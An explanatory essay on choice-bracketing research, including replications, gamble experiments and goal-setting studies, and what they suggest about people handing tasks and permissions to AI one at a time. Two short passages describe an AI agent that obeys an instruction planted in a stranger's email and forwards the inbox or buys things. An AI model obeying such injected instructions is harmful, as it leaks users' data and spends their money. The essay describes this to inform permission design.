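# Choice bracketing and the decision to hand tasks to AI one at a time

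## What choice bracketing is and why it matters for handing work to AI

Choice bracketing is the way a person groups choices before judging them. The standard definitions come from *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999), a review of research from psychology and economics. A person brackets broadly when they assess the consequences of all their choices together, and narrowly when they make each choice in isolation. In an example from *Choice Bracketing revisited* (Wong and Feldman, 2025), someone deciding whether to have a doughnut after work can consider just that doughnut, which seems like a little treat, or a year of doughnuts, one for each of 260 working days, which raises a question about health. The 1999 review's main conclusion is that people often bracket narrowly when they could feasibly have done otherwise, and that they generally end up worse off for it. Wong and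 Feldman reran seven of the reviewed experiments and found support for six.

People now make many repeated choices of this kind about AI systems. An office worker lets an AI assistant draft a reply on Monday, summarise a contract on Tuesday and access her calendar on Thursday. Each of these is a handover, meaning one decision by a person to let an AI system do a task, make a choice or use a permission. The person who decides what to hand over, and on whose behalf the system acts, is the principal. Principals who bracket handovers narrowly could accept every one and end up with a collection they would have refused as a whole. Such a collection is an unwanted total, and some writers on AI fear that it could amount to a loss of control.

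No study seems to have tested this from end to end. Most bracketing experiments concern money, food or leisure, so applying their results to AI requires an inference, which depends on how bracketing changes the choice.

Bracketing is also different from the effect of comparing options, which the 1999 review placed under the same heading. In one of the experiments, people set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had 70 relevant projects and a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had 10 projects and a 4.9. People who saw both candidates gave more weight to experience than people who saw only one. Each candidate made the other easier to judge, but the two were not parts of a combined outcome. A principal who tries two AI assistants side by side before subscribing to one is also comparing options. She would be bracketing broadly if she asked what it would be like to have the assistant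 handle her mail, accounts and diary together. Wong and Feldman complain that researchers have not separated these ideas well, and ask for sharper definitions and hypotheses that could be proved wrong.

### Four routes from the bracket to the choice

The simplest way bracketing affects choices, according to the review, is through small harms that add up. A harm can be too small to matter in one choice but large over many, as with a smoker who thinks about today's cigarette and never about the 365 he smokes in a year. Similarly, a sales manager might let an AI assistant listen to a customer call and write her a summary. Missing one call makes almost no difference to her, but if she does this with every call for a year, she will not have heard a customer speak in that time, and she may mind that a good deal.

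Choices can also change what a person wants later, which the review discusses under habit formation. Smoking a cigarette today makes tomorrow's more tempting, and a smoker who considers only today's cigarette ignores that effect. Similarly, a student who lets a chatbot write the opening paragraph of an essay may find the next blank page slightly more unpleasant, which makes handing over the next opening easier to accept. A full assessment of the first handover would include its effect on later ones.

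The third way bracketing matters is through trade-offs between choices. The review's labour example is a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers by Camerer and colleagues. A driver who aims to earn a fixed sum each day goes home early on busy days, when an hour on the road pays well, and works late on slow ones. He could earn more for the same work by moving hours from slow days to busy ones, but he never considers this if he thinks about one day at a time. Similarly, a principal might have one hour a day to check what her AI system produces. If she asks only whether each output deserves ten minutes, she will often decide that it does, and she can spend the whole hour on meeting notes and have no time left to check the tax return.

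Finally, some properties, such as variety, belong only to a set. In another of the reviewed experiments, people scheduled one pleasant and one unpleasant gardening job, and one pleasant and one unpleasant piece of reading, over two weekends. Those who saw everything at once tended to spread out the pleasant and unpleasant activities more than those who scheduled the gardening first and the reading separately. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, studied the related tendency to pick more variety when choosing several items together than when choosing them one by one. With AI, a teacher might have a chatbot write thirty school reports that each read well, only for two parents to compare theirs and find the same three sentences in both. The teacher could not have found this repetition by checking any single report.

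The adding-up effect can occur even when choices don't affect one another. The sales manager goes wrong because she treats each small loss as zero. In the other three cases, one choice changes what another is worth.

### Why people bracket narrowly

Read and colleagues also asked why a person uses one bracket rather than another. Limited mental capacity is the obvious candidate. Twenty yes-or-no decisions about handing over tasks allow 1,048,576 combinations, and even checking only how each pair of tasks fits together would mean considering 190 pairs, which is more than people work through. Wong and Feldman cite research by Brown and colleagues that examined how making a choice about retirement annuities more complex can push people towards valuing an annuity narrowly.

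A second cause is inertia. People tend to work on a problem in the form in which they meet it, so they judge choices one at a time if the choices arrive that way. Shops and banks can take advantage of this, deliberately or by accident. Hadar, Danziger and Morwitz (2021) contrast credit cards whose holders must collect at least 2,500 points before redeeming any with a card whose holders may redeem any number at any purchase. The first kind of scheme may lead customers to think about many purchases together, and the second to think about one at a time. Similarly, an AI assistant that asks for access to the calendar one day and the inbox the next presents two choices, while one that asks for both during set-up presents something closer to one. If inertia works here as it does elsewhere, the designer influences how users bracket these choices, intentionally or not.

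People also sort choices by rules of thumb they already hold. In Wong and Feldman's example, a handful of nuts eaten at three in the afternoon is a snack and therefore an indulgence, while the same handful in a salad at noon is just part of lunch. A writer might similarly count "asking the AI for ideas" against a private limit but not "having it tidy this paragraph", though the tidying changes more of the text. Even if she kept a running total of her AI use, it would then be too low.

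The last cause is motive, since a narrow bracket is sometimes useful to the person who adopts it. A yearly allowance lets a dieter eat cake today and promise to make up for it in the spring, but a daily limit rules this out. Read and colleagues accept that narrower bracketing produces better decisions in some situations, and a student's rule of "no chatbot for this essay" could be an example. "Just this once" is also a narrow bracket, but people use it to excuse giving in to temptation. A principal who judges handovers one at a time may therefore be doing so deliberately, rather than failing to add up their effects.

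Some evidence weighs against relying too heavily on capacity as an explanation. *Choice Bracketing: Determinants and Mechanisms*, a manuscript from York University in Canada, reports two experiments in which an association between choices could prompt people to bracket broadly, and in which the effects on risk-taking probably did not come from computation. If that is right, reminding people that two handovers belong together might have some of the effect one would expect only from adding them up. The experiments concerned risky choices, though, so their results may not apply to decisions such as who writes the minutes.

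### When the bracket cannot matter

Suppose a principal faces several possible handovers and the value of each is independent of the rest. The total value is then a plain sum,

V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ,

where each term depends on one decision only. A sum like this is largest when every term is as large as it can be. The narrow bracketer picks the better option in each choice, the broad bracketer picks the best combination, and they end up with the same list. This assumes that no shared limit ties the choices together, such as a fixed budget or that one hour of checking time. Given that, it does not matter how lazily or how carefully the person thinks about the whole.

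More generally, an observer can tell a narrow bracketer from a broad one if and only if the person would pay more for some bundle in one choice than in another. A trader could exploit such a gap by selling the narrow bracketer the bundle in the choice where they would pay more for it and buying it back in the choice where they would pay less. Without a gap, narrow and broad bracketers behave identically. For AI, a practical test might be whether the principal would pay as much to have the assistant take over the expense claims if it already did fifteen other jobs as she would if it did none.

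Read and Loewenstein illustrated the same idea with a graph that has oranges on one axis, candy bars on the other, and a curve joining the combinations a person likes equally well. The curve is straight if eating one candy bar doesn't change the benefit of the next, and it bows if the first makes the second less welcome. Spacing the candy bars out in time straightens the curve, because one eaten yesterday reduces the enjoyment of today's less than one eaten a minute ago. This is a reason to doubt that handovers spread over months interact very much. But they may still interact, because appetite recovers by itself overnight, while a permission granted in March is still in force in June unless the person revokes it.

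*Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, a theoretical paper that includes an experiment, lists settings where earlier work suggests that narrow bracketing affects behaviour, including labour supply, investment, retirement saving and everyday consumption. It also distinguishes narrow bracketing from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. The two often occur together. For example, the possible loss makes a good bet frightening when it is offered once but not when it is offered fifty times. A principal who hands over too much need not be loss-averse, so we may learn little about her from an experiment whose effect depends on fear of losing money.

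### How handovers can interact

Bracketing therefore matters only if people ignore small downsides or if the handovers affect one another. Handovers could affect one another in at least four ways. The bracketing experiments have not measured any of these, and the case for each rests on how the tasks fit together.

The first is loss of the skill needed to check the system. An accountant who hands over the drafting of accounts still reconciles the bank statements herself, so she keeps noticing when a draft looks wrong. If she then hands over the reconciliations, and later the client queries, she gets less practice and becomes worse at catching mistakes in the drafts. The third handover therefore makes the first riskier, which she would miss if she considered the third alone.

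The harm from losing a fallback depends on the principal's spare capacity. If an AI service goes down for a day or the provider doubles the price, a principal with two free hours can take back two one-hour tasks without much trouble, but she can't take back ten. The harm from an outage therefore grows faster than the number of tasks she has handed over. Something similar applies to a person who could have taught the job to a colleague while she still did it.

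A system that handles several tasks can make the same error in each. If it misreads a date format in both the invoices and the cash forecast, the two documents will agree with each other and both will be wrong. Two independent checks that each miss one mistake in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but if they always miss the same mistakes, they will still miss one in ten. Correlation doesn't raise the average number of errors, so it does no extra harm when the tasks have no bearing on each other. It matters when one task used to serve as a check on another, or when two failures at once do more than twice the harm of one.

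Permissions are the clearest example, because two permissions can create a risk together that neither creates alone. In a simplified picture, an agent can't leak a principal's private mail if it can read the mail but not send anything out, or if it can send messages but not see anything private. If it has both permissions, a stranger could put an instruction in an incoming email, and the agent might follow it and forward the rest of the inbox.

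Interaction between tasks can also be a benefit. An assistant with access to both the calendar and the mail can arrange a meeting, but with access to only one it mostly cannot. A person who judges handovers one at a time may therefore hand over too little, if the gains appear only when several tasks go together. The theory of bracketing does not imply that she will hand over too much.

### Twenty tasks, worked through

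An invented example makes the difference between these cases exact. A principal has twenty similar tasks, and every one she hands over saves her 10 points of effort. Her ability to catch the AI system's mistakes weakens as she hands over more, so that each task she has handed over costs her 1 point for every task handed over in total. With n tasks, the cost is n points on each of n tasks, and the value of the whole arrangement is

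10n − n².

Judged alone, each task is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points, so a principal who considers each task as if it were the only one accepts all twenty. She expects 180 points but gets 200 − 400 = −200. The 380-point difference comes entirely from interactions between tasks, because twenty tasks make 190 pairs and each pair lowers the total by 2 points. Handing over five tasks is best, for a total of 50 − 25 = 25. The total falls to zero at ten tasks and is negative beyond that.

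She can avoid this without foreseeing any of it. The nth handover adds 11 − 2n points to the total, so the first five add 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the sixth adds −1. A principal who counts what she has already handed over, and asks what one more would add, stops at five.

In a second invented case, each task brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 4, regardless of what happens to the others. Each is worth 6 and all twenty are worth 120, so narrow and broad bracketers both correctly hand over everything. In a third case, each task brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.2, again regardless of the others, but the principal ignores any loss below 2. Each task therefore seems to be worth 1 but is actually worth −0.2. Handing over all twenty brings a gain of 20 and a loss of 24, for a net loss of 4.

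| Invented case | One task alone | All twenty | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers interact (10n − n²) | 9 | −200 | 5 |
| Independent, all costs counted | 6 | 120 | 20 |
| Independent, costs below 2 ignored | seems 1, is −0.2 | −4 | 0 |

In the third case, the bracket matters even though the tasks are independent. This may look like an exception to the rule, but the rule fails here because the principal doesn't perceive the total cost as the sum of the separate costs. She perceives a cost of 1.2 as zero, and two such costs together as 2.4. Offering her just two tasks at once would be enough to help, because she would see a gain of 2 against a cost of 2.4 and decline.

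The principal who stops at five in the first case fits neither textbook type, because she neither judges each handover alone nor considers all twenty together. Experimenters have tended to overlook people like her. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, point out that researchers often assume narrow bracketing from experiments that show only a failure to bracket broadly. In the example, a principal who handed over twelve tasks would have failed to bracket broadly, but she would not be a narrow bracketer, who would hand over all twenty.

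Counting backwards works here because the principal can see the loss from the sixth task when she decides, whereas a loss of skill might take a year to show. It also depends on the tasks being alike. If they differ, the first five offered may not be the five most worth handing over. And it fails when the interaction is a benefit, so that each handover makes the others more valuable. Suppose n handovers were worth n² − 3n points. The first would lose 2 points, so a principal who looks only at what she has done so far would never begin. She would have to look ahead to see that all twenty together would be worth 340.

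Showing the principal the total would not fully solve the problem either. In the first case, if she sees −200 and can only accept or reject the whole set, she will reject it and end up with 0. That is much better than −200 but less than the 25 she could have had by taking back only the right fifteen tasks. She can't identify those tasks from the total alone.

A joint display puts several handovers side by side for the principal to add up herself, while a summed display gives her the combined result. For any such display, we can ask whether it changes what people choose and whether the total it shows them is one they do not want. Either can be true without the other. A list of twenty permissions might scare someone into revoking half of them even though the whole set was serving her well, as in the case worth 120 points. Another person might see a total of −200, dislike it, and carry on as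 before.

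## Two gambles judged apart, side by side and as a sum

Gambles are convenient for testing displays because nobody disputes how the amounts add up. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at the same time and to examine both before answering. In the first, they could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. In the second, they could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the risky loss. Overall, 73% chose the sure gain with the risky loss, and only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss.

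The popular pair is the worse one:

| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | 240 − 0 = $240 gain | 240 − 1,000 = $760 loss |
| Risky gain and sure loss | 1,000 − 750 = $250 gain | 0 − 750 = $750 loss |

The chances are the same in both rows, and the second pair is $10 better in each column. Economists say the second pair dominates the first, meaning that anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it. (The two gambles depend on separate draws, so a person with the worse pair could still end up with more money.) When Tversky and Kahneman gave 86 other people a choice between the two rows, with the gambles already added together, all 86 chose the better pair.

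Real money made little difference. In another version, Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50 and let one participant in ten play the chosen gambles. They also added a third decision that offered only gains, so that nobody would lose money overall. Of the 126 participants, 60% chose the worse pair and 6% chose the better one.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the choices by how people value gains and losses. For most people, the first few hundred dollars of a gain matter more than the next few hundred, so a sure $240 seems better than a 25% chance of $1,000. Losses work the same way, so losing $750 for certain feels worse than a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Each choice is therefore a reasonable matter of taste on its own, and only combining them is a mistake.

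Adding $1,000 to each outcome of the risky loss turns it into the risky gain, so the two gambles carry the same risk. The risky gain is worth $250 on average, so a person who takes the sure $240 gives up $10 to avoid that risk, then accepts it in the second decision. If she swapped both choices, she would still face one gamble and would keep the $10. Similarly, a shop owner might pay £30 a month to insure against her AI system's mistakes in advertising, but turn down insurance at £20 a month against equally likely and equally costly mistakes in ordering. She would save £10 a month, at the same risk, by insuring the ordering instead.

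Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that this can happen to almost any narrow bracketer. They use the risk premium, which is the average value of a gamble minus the sure amount that the person finds equally good. If adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble changes her risk premium, there is a pair of choices in which she gives up money for nothing, and the amount can be nearly as large as the change. This can happen even if she neither fears losses nor seeks risks.

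### The same pairs shown in three ways

Wong and Feldman included the paired gambles in their replication, a Registered Report. Reviewers approve the plan for such a report before the researchers collect data, which leaves little room to adjust the tests to fit the results. They chose seven of the 18 studies in the 1999 review and left out the rest mainly because those were field studies or overlapped with the chosen ones. They recruited 896 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person answered all seven problems in a random order and saw one randomly chosen version of each.

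The researchers had decided in advance to call the replication a success if at least five of the seven results were in the same direction as the originals. Six were, and the exception was a problem about repeated bets. A result could count towards that total without reproducing the full original effect. In the salary experiment, people offered the programmer with better grades 1.05 points more on an 11-point pay scale when each person saw only one candidate, and 0.10 points more when they saw both. The original participants who saw both had offered more to the candidate with more experience, although that reversal was not statistically significant.

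Wong and Feldman used three versions of the paired gambles. In the first, people made the original two decisions separately. The second offered a single choice between the two pairs and listed the parts of each, for example a sure gain of $240 combined with a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The third offered the same choice with the parts of each pair added up, as in the table above.

| Version | Worse pair | Better pair | Another combination |
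|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions | 185 (61%) | 10 (3%) | 107 (35%) |
| One choice, parts listed | 188 (64%) | 108 (36%) | not offered |
| One choice, parts added up | 20 (7%) | 278 (93%) | not offered |

Wong and Feldman compared only people who chose one of the two pairs. When participants made two separate decisions, that was 195 of 302 people, of whom 10, or 5%, chose the better pair (3.3% of all 302). The figure rose to 36% when the researchers listed the parts of each pair and to 93% when they added the parts up. They describe the effect as possibly among the strongest in research on decision-making. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.36 when they compared the two separate decisions with the listed version and 0.87 when they compared them with the added-up version.

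Listing the parts probably helped somewhat, but by less than the rise from 5% to 36% suggests. The share of people choosing the worse pair did not fall; it was 61% with two decisions and 64% with listed pairs. But the listed version left out two combinations that 107 people had chosen in the first version, the two sure options and the two risky ones. Neither is a clear mistake, since a cautious person might prefer a certain loss of $510 to a gamble. If those 107 people had been forced to choose between the remaining pairs and had split evenly, the better pair would have reached 21% with no help from the display. To reach 36% that way, about 100 of the 107 would have had to choose the better pair, which seems unlikely.

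This problem doesn't affect the much larger benefit of adding up, because the second and third versions offered the same two options. Rabin and Weizsäcker also found that benefit when they kept all four combinations available. In their laboratory experiment, participants had both decisions on one sheet of paper and played for real money, with amounts up to £10. Of the 53 people who made two separate decisions, 28% chose the worse pair, while none of the 45 who saw the four totals did. In a survey of the American public with imaginary amounts up to $1,000, the share choosing it fell from 66% to 6%. Still, only 24% of the people who saw the totals chose the risky gain with the sure loss, and most of the others chose one of the two combinations that are not clear mistakes.

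People were no more likely to add the two gambles together on their own when the stakes were larger. When Rabin and Weizsäcker multiplied imaginary amounts by 100, the share choosing the worse pair rose from 34% to 54%.

Showing people the totals does not always stop them from choosing the worse option. In another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's problems, one combination gave even chances of losing $1,000 or nothing, and another gave even chances of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. The second is plainly better, but 29% of people chose the first even when shown the totals, compared with about 50% who chose it through two separate decisions. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. They suggest, without much confidence, that the $1,000 loss looks larger beside a small gain than beside zero.

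### Whether this is bracketing

Wong and Feldman find bracketing hard to tell apart from framing and mental accounting, as well as from the effect of comparing options. Framing covers any change in how a person sees a choice, and in mental accounting people assign spending and other acts to separate mental budgets. Wong and Feldman add that nobody has said when a set of choices counts as broad, or when a change in presentation makes it broader.

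The confusion affects the paired gambles too. The 1999 review discussed them under two headings, "choice bracketing" and "outcome editing", which concerns whether people combine the parts of an outcome before judging it. When Wong and Feldman describe their design, they call the version with listed parts "choice bracketing" and the version with totals "outcome editing". When they report their results, they swap the names.

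Rabin and Weizsäcker define a narrow bracketer more precisely, as someone who applies her ranking of outcomes to each decision separately instead of to all the combinations her decisions could produce. By this definition, someone who chooses between two listed pairs is making only one decision, so she cannot be bracketing narrowly across them. But 64% of people given this choice chose the worse pair. They saw the combinations but did not work out what each one added up to.

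People can therefore go wrong in two ways, by considering decisions separately or by considering them together without adding up the results. This distinction holds regardless of the dispute over names, and so does the finding that far more people choose well when someone else does the adding. The experiment doesn't support the idea that people will judge a combination correctly once they treat it as one.

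What the problem is called would matter more to someone designing a remedy for AI users. If it were only framing, describing each permission more clearly might be enough. If it were mental accounting, the designer might move a permission from "convenience" to "security" in the settings. With either change, the user still wouldn't learn what several permissions allow together, which, judging by the gambles, is what she most needs to know.

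### Permissions listed and permissions combined

Suppose an AI assistant's settings page has a separate switch for each of four permissions: read mail, open links, pay with the saved card and delete messages. The page shows all four together, but it resembles the version of the gambles in which people did worst. Tversky and Kahneman's students also had both decisions in front of them and were told to examine both, but they answered each one separately. A choice between two packages of permissions, with the contents of each spelled out, would be closer to the listed pairs.

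A summed display would show the user something like "With these settings, an email from a stranger could lead the assistant to buy something and delete the receipt." If people respond to permissions as they did to the gambles, this sentence would change more decisions than the list, even though a careful reader could deduce it from the list. The experiments did not involve permissions, so this is an inference.

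The difference may be larger for permissions. The gambles required only two simple additions, while four permissions can form 11 combinations of two or more, only some of them harmless. Tversky and Kahneman thought that practical problems such as choosing investments were too complex for people to combine options without "computational aids", even if they wanted to. A program that works out what a set of permissions allows would be such an aid.

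But once someone had added up the amounts, one pair of gambles was better in every respect, and participants only had to notice that $250 is more than $240 and that losing $750 is better than losing $760. Permissions usually don't offer such a clearly better option. The user who reads about the stranger's email still has to decide whether the danger is worth the convenience, and two sensible people could read the same sentence and choose differently. The effect of a summed display on permissions might therefore be much smaller than the rise from 36% to 93%, and a researcher could not measure it by counting right answers.

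### Adding things that have no common unit

A gain of $240 and a loss of $1,000 add up to a loss of $760. The effects of handing tasks to AI are harder to combine. Suppose an office manager lets an AI system write the minutes, read the staff files and approve small invoices. She loses four hours of writing practice a week, and the system gains access to 1,200 files and can spend up to £3,000 a month without asking her. These are losses of skill, privacy and authority, and there is no natural way to add hours, files and pounds together.

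A designer could convert them into scores, but would then have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose one arrangement scores 6 for lost skill and 2 for access, and another scores 2 and 5. With equal weights, the first totals 8 and looks worse than the second, which totals 7. If access counts double, the totals become 10 and 12, and the second looks worse even though neither arrangement has changed. A company that sells the system could choose weights that make its product look harmless, and a worried regulator could choose different ones.

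A psychological account, in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, specifies which outcomes a person evaluates together, how she combines them, and what she treats as neutral. In the gambles, the experimenters had fixed the list of outcomes, which could be combined by arithmetic, and zero dollars was the obvious neutral point. For the office manager, the designer has to decide whether the calendar access she granted last year belongs in the total, and whether to measure her lost practice against what she did before she had the system or against what a typical manager does now.

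The designer could avoid weights by reporting separate totals for hours, files and pounds, which would be more honest than a single score. If three permissions each opened some of the staff files, for instance, the manager would see how many files the system could read altogether. But she would have to combine the categories herself, so the display would still be partly a list.

Even when there is a common unit, whoever calculates the total can get it wrong. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) distinguishes narrow bracketing from correlation neglect, which means treating related risks as if they were independent. In Zhang's model, a narrow bracketer can understand how the risks are related and still make each choice in isolation, while a person with correlation neglect considers everything together but uses the wrong probabilities. A display that added up the risks for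 the manager but neglected correlation would give her the wrong answer, for instance by treating two AI services that run on the same data centre as unlikely to fail together.

A correct total can also be worded in more than one way. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students chose between two programmes for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. When the first was described as letting 400 people die, only 22% of another group chose it, though the outcomes were the same. Tversky and Kahneman note that people who compare the two versions of the paired gambles can see which one to trust, while in the disease problem it is not obvious which preference to give up. A user might likewise reject a permission described as "the assistant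 can read 14,000 of your messages" but welcome the same permission described as "the assistant saves you from sorting 14,000 messages".

Wong and Feldman propose asking participants in experiments about their own goals and checking which display brings them closer to those goals, so that researchers need not assume which choice is better. A designer could similarly ask the office manager, before she grants any permissions, what the system must never be able to do. If she answers that staff files must stay inside the firm, and her permissions together would let the system email them to a stranger, she would not want the combination by her own standard, and nobody would have to weigh the value of a staff file against hours of writing practice.

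## How wide a bracket must be, tested with desserts and concert tickets

Two gambles have one obvious total, but a repeated choice can be added up over any period. The doughnut eater's 260 doughnuts a year, for instance, are also five a week or about 20 a month. Wong and Feldman point out that researchers usually compare only two brackets, calling one narrow and the other broad. If bracketing is a matter of degree, each step from a day towards a year should change people's choices a little more. To test this, Wong and Feldman added a third bracket to two of the experiments in their replication.

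### Puddings on one page, two pages or seven

Participants imagined attending a week-long event in another city and eating every meal in a hotel. The hotel offered free bread pudding, which was delicious but high in calories. One group chose which days to eat the pudding for the whole week on one page. Another chose for the weekdays on one page and for the weekend on the next.

People who planned the week on one page chose pudding on 3.37 days on average, and people with two pages chose it on 3.96. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread among people, was 0.29, which researchers usually call small. The original experiment had only 44 participants and a d of 1.21. (A table in the replication gives different averages, 3.66 and 4.15 days. The figures in the text are more likely to be right, because they produce the reported d of 0.29, while those in the table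 would produce 0.26.)

Neither group saw a count of puddings or calories, so the single page showed the choices together without adding them up. With the gambles, listing the parts together had helped far less than adding them up. But counting ticks on a page is much easier than combining probabilities, and participants may have done it unprompted.

The 1999 review used this experiment to illustrate bracketing by existing categories, in this case weekdays and weekends. A person who thinks "a couple of puddings is fine" might apply that standard once to a single page and choose two, or apply it separately to the weekdays and the weekend and choose four.

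Wong and Feldman's new group ordered on seven pages, one for each day. They found no reliable difference between this group and the one that ordered on two pages, although the seven-page group should have ordered more pudding if smaller brackets always had that effect. The estimated d was 0.11, and its 95% confidence interval reached 0.27 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A further effect almost as large as the first is therefore still possible, and the published figures don't show which of the two groups ordered more.

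The seven pages may also have been a weak test. Participants read at the start that they would order for every day from Monday to Sunday, and the pages came within minutes of each other, so people could easily keep the whole week in mind. Wong and Feldman suspect a similar problem in the repeated bets, the one experiment that failed to replicate. The original students expected to come back to the classroom and bet again, while the online participants knew they were deciding only once. Someone who hands tasks to an AI system in March, May and August is much less likely to keep them all in mind.

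### One concert ticket, three budgets

In the other experiment, participants imagined being a poor university student with a fixed entertainment budget. They had already spent $50, and a concert that they wanted to attend that night cost $30. The versions differed in the budget period and the date:

| Budget | Date | Left before the ticket | Bought the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 a week | Last day of the week | $0 | 45% |
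| $200 a month | Seventh day of the month | $150 | 76% |
| $2,400 a year | Seventh day of the year | $2,350 | 73% |

In every version, the student has spent the same amount in the same seven days, and the budgets allow roughly the same spending per week. Yet far more people bought the ticket when the budget was monthly than when it was weekly. Extending the budget from a month to a year made no reliable difference.

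Wong and Feldman doubt that the width of the bracket explains this. They think people may have compared the ticket with the limit on a mental account, so what mattered was whether the account had money left. The weekly account had none, while the monthly account had $150 and the yearly account had $2,350, either of which easily covers a $30 ticket. If people had responded to the length of the period, the yearly budget should have changed their choices further.

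That last inference isn't conclusive, because about a quarter of people may think a poor student shouldn't spend $30 on a concert, whatever the budget. A better test would change the period without changing the balance. Researchers could tell participants that it is the last day of the month and that they have spent all $200. If they refused the ticket as often as people with an empty weekly budget, the empty account would explain the result. If they refused less often, the length of the period would matter too. Wong and Feldman call for experiments that test bracketing, mental accounting and goals against one another, though they don't propose this design.

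The wider bracket led to less pudding but more concerts, so broad bracketing doesn't always restrain people. A week of calories was harder to overlook on one page than on two. With the monthly budget, people could see that they still had $150 free to spend.

Whether the extra spending is a mistake depends on the rest of the month. A student who expects three quiet weeks can afford the concert and would miss a good evening by sticking to a weekly limit. But a student who spends $80 every week because there is still money in the monthly budget will run out after two and a half weeks. The experiment covered only one ticket, so we can't tell which of these students the participants resembled.

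### Reviews and allowances for AI use

Neither experiment involved AI, so what follows is inference. Once a review of AI use covers enough to change the decision, extending it over a longer period may achieve little. The invented principal who ignored any cost below 2 would decline to hand tasks to AI as soon as she saw two of them together, and she would still decline if she saw all twenty.

The result is different when handovers make one another worse. In the invented case where n tasks are worth 10n − n², suppose the principal considers them in groups of five. Each group seems worth 50 − 25 = 25 points, so she accepts all four and expects 100 points. She gets −200, the same as if she had considered the tasks one by one. A group of ten seems worth 0, and she sees a loss only if she considers eleven or more tasks together. The bracket has to be wide enough to include the tasks that affect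 one another, and we can't learn from the pudding experiment how wide that is for AI.

The concert experiment suggests a problem with allowances. Suppose a trainee programmer wants to keep writing most of her own code, so she limits herself to two AI-written functions a day, or at most 40 in a month of 20 working days. She needs no help on ten of those days and would like four functions on each of the other ten. Under the daily limit she can use only 20, because she can't carry over what she doesn't use on easy days. A monthly limit of 40 seems equally strict, but it would let her use all 40, twice as many.

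She might be right to prefer the allowance if help is most valuable on the difficult functions, though those may also be the ones that would have taught her the most.

### Why people set themselves daily goals

The New York taxi drivers may have had a good reason to aim for a fixed income each day, even though it cost them money. A daily target, like a dieter's daily limit on cake, stops people from excusing a lapse by promising to make up for it later. Read and colleagues called this use of narrow bracketing for self-control "motivational bracketing."

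The review appeared with two short commentaries, Keren's *The Explanatory Power of Choice Bracketing* (1999) and Laibson's *Commentary on "Choice Bracketing" by Read, Loewenstein and Rabin* (1999). Laibson had published a model of impatience in 1997, and economists later used it to work out when narrow goals help. In that model, people give extra weight to what they feel now. A person planning next week weighs Tuesday's effort and its later rewards evenly, but on Tuesday gives the rewards less weight than the effort.

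*Motivational Goal Bracketing* (Nafziger and Koch, 2019) combines this model with goals that people dislike missing. To illustrate with the paper's formulas, suppose a student would like to study for 60 minutes on each of two days, but on any given day she values everything in the future at 80% of its full worth. Without a goal, she stops after 48 minutes. A daily goal of 60 minutes is enough to keep her studying for the full hour, because she doesn't want to fall short.

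If she instead has a single goal of 120 minutes over both days, she knows on the first day that she will make up any shortfall the next day, and the next day's effort seems 20% easier to her. She studies for about 53 minutes and leaves 67 for the second day. She still reaches 120, but the uneven split is more tiring than an even one because, in the model, each extra minute in a day is harder than the one before. If she foresees this when she sets the goal, she will choose a slightly lower one. If she overestimates her willpower, she may put off so much that she misses the goal.

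Nafziger and Koch tested the theory on students at Aarhus University in Denmark, who earned half a krone each time they correctly counted the zeros in a table. Students could do up to 1,000 tables online between Monday and Friday and earn at most about $83. Before the week began, 78 students set a separate goal for each day and 77 set one for the whole week. Nobody faced a penalty for missing a goal.

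The daily goals added up to an average of 789 tables, and the weekly goals averaged 682. Students with daily goals also did more work, counting 690 tables compared with 521 for students with weekly goals. The evidence is stronger for the difference in work than for the difference in goals. In one kind of analysis, the difference in goals was statistically significant only after adjusting for gender and counting speed.

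The daily bracket seems to have worked mainly by leading students to set higher goals. In a follow-up, Nafziger and Koch had all 150 students set daily goals but showed half of them only the weekly sum during the working week. This time the two groups set almost equal goals, 796 tables for those who saw their daily goals and 791 for those who saw the sum. They counted 572 and 649 tables respectively, but the difference was not reliable. Students who saw the weekly sum did less on Monday and more on Friday. Seeing daily goals therefore changed when students worked, but there is no sign that it made them work more once they had set their goals.

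### The price of a narrow goal

Koch and Nafziger (2016) describe the choice of bracket as a trade-off, because a broad goal protects people against bad luck but gives them more opportunity to slack. A student who falls ill on Wednesday misses that day's goal but can still meet a weekly one.

Strict enforcement can make this worse. In another part of the 2019 experiment, students had to complete at least one table every day, a task of less than a minute, to receive any payment. Nafziger and Koch expected the requirement to help people get started, but many dropped out, and students with both daily goals and the requirement averaged only 487 tables. Those who stayed did about as much as students with daily goals and no requirement.

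*A Field Experiment on Subgoal Framing to Boost Volunteering* (Rai, Sharif and colleagues, 2022) studied the same trade-off among 9,108 volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American charity that offers counselling by text message. Volunteers promise 200 hours in a year, but fewer than 5% of those who had been there at least a year had kept the promise. For 12 weeks, the charity sent emails suggesting that some volunteers do four hours every week and others eight hours every two weeks. A third group got the usual advice to do "some hours every week".

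Both specific goals increased volunteering by roughly 8% to 9%, or about four minutes a week per person. The weekly goal did no better than the two-week one, although people in a pilot study had predicted it would better prevent procrastination. The effect of the two-week goal also lasted longer. As with the puddings, narrowing the bracket had an effect up to a point, after which narrowing it further made no detectable difference.

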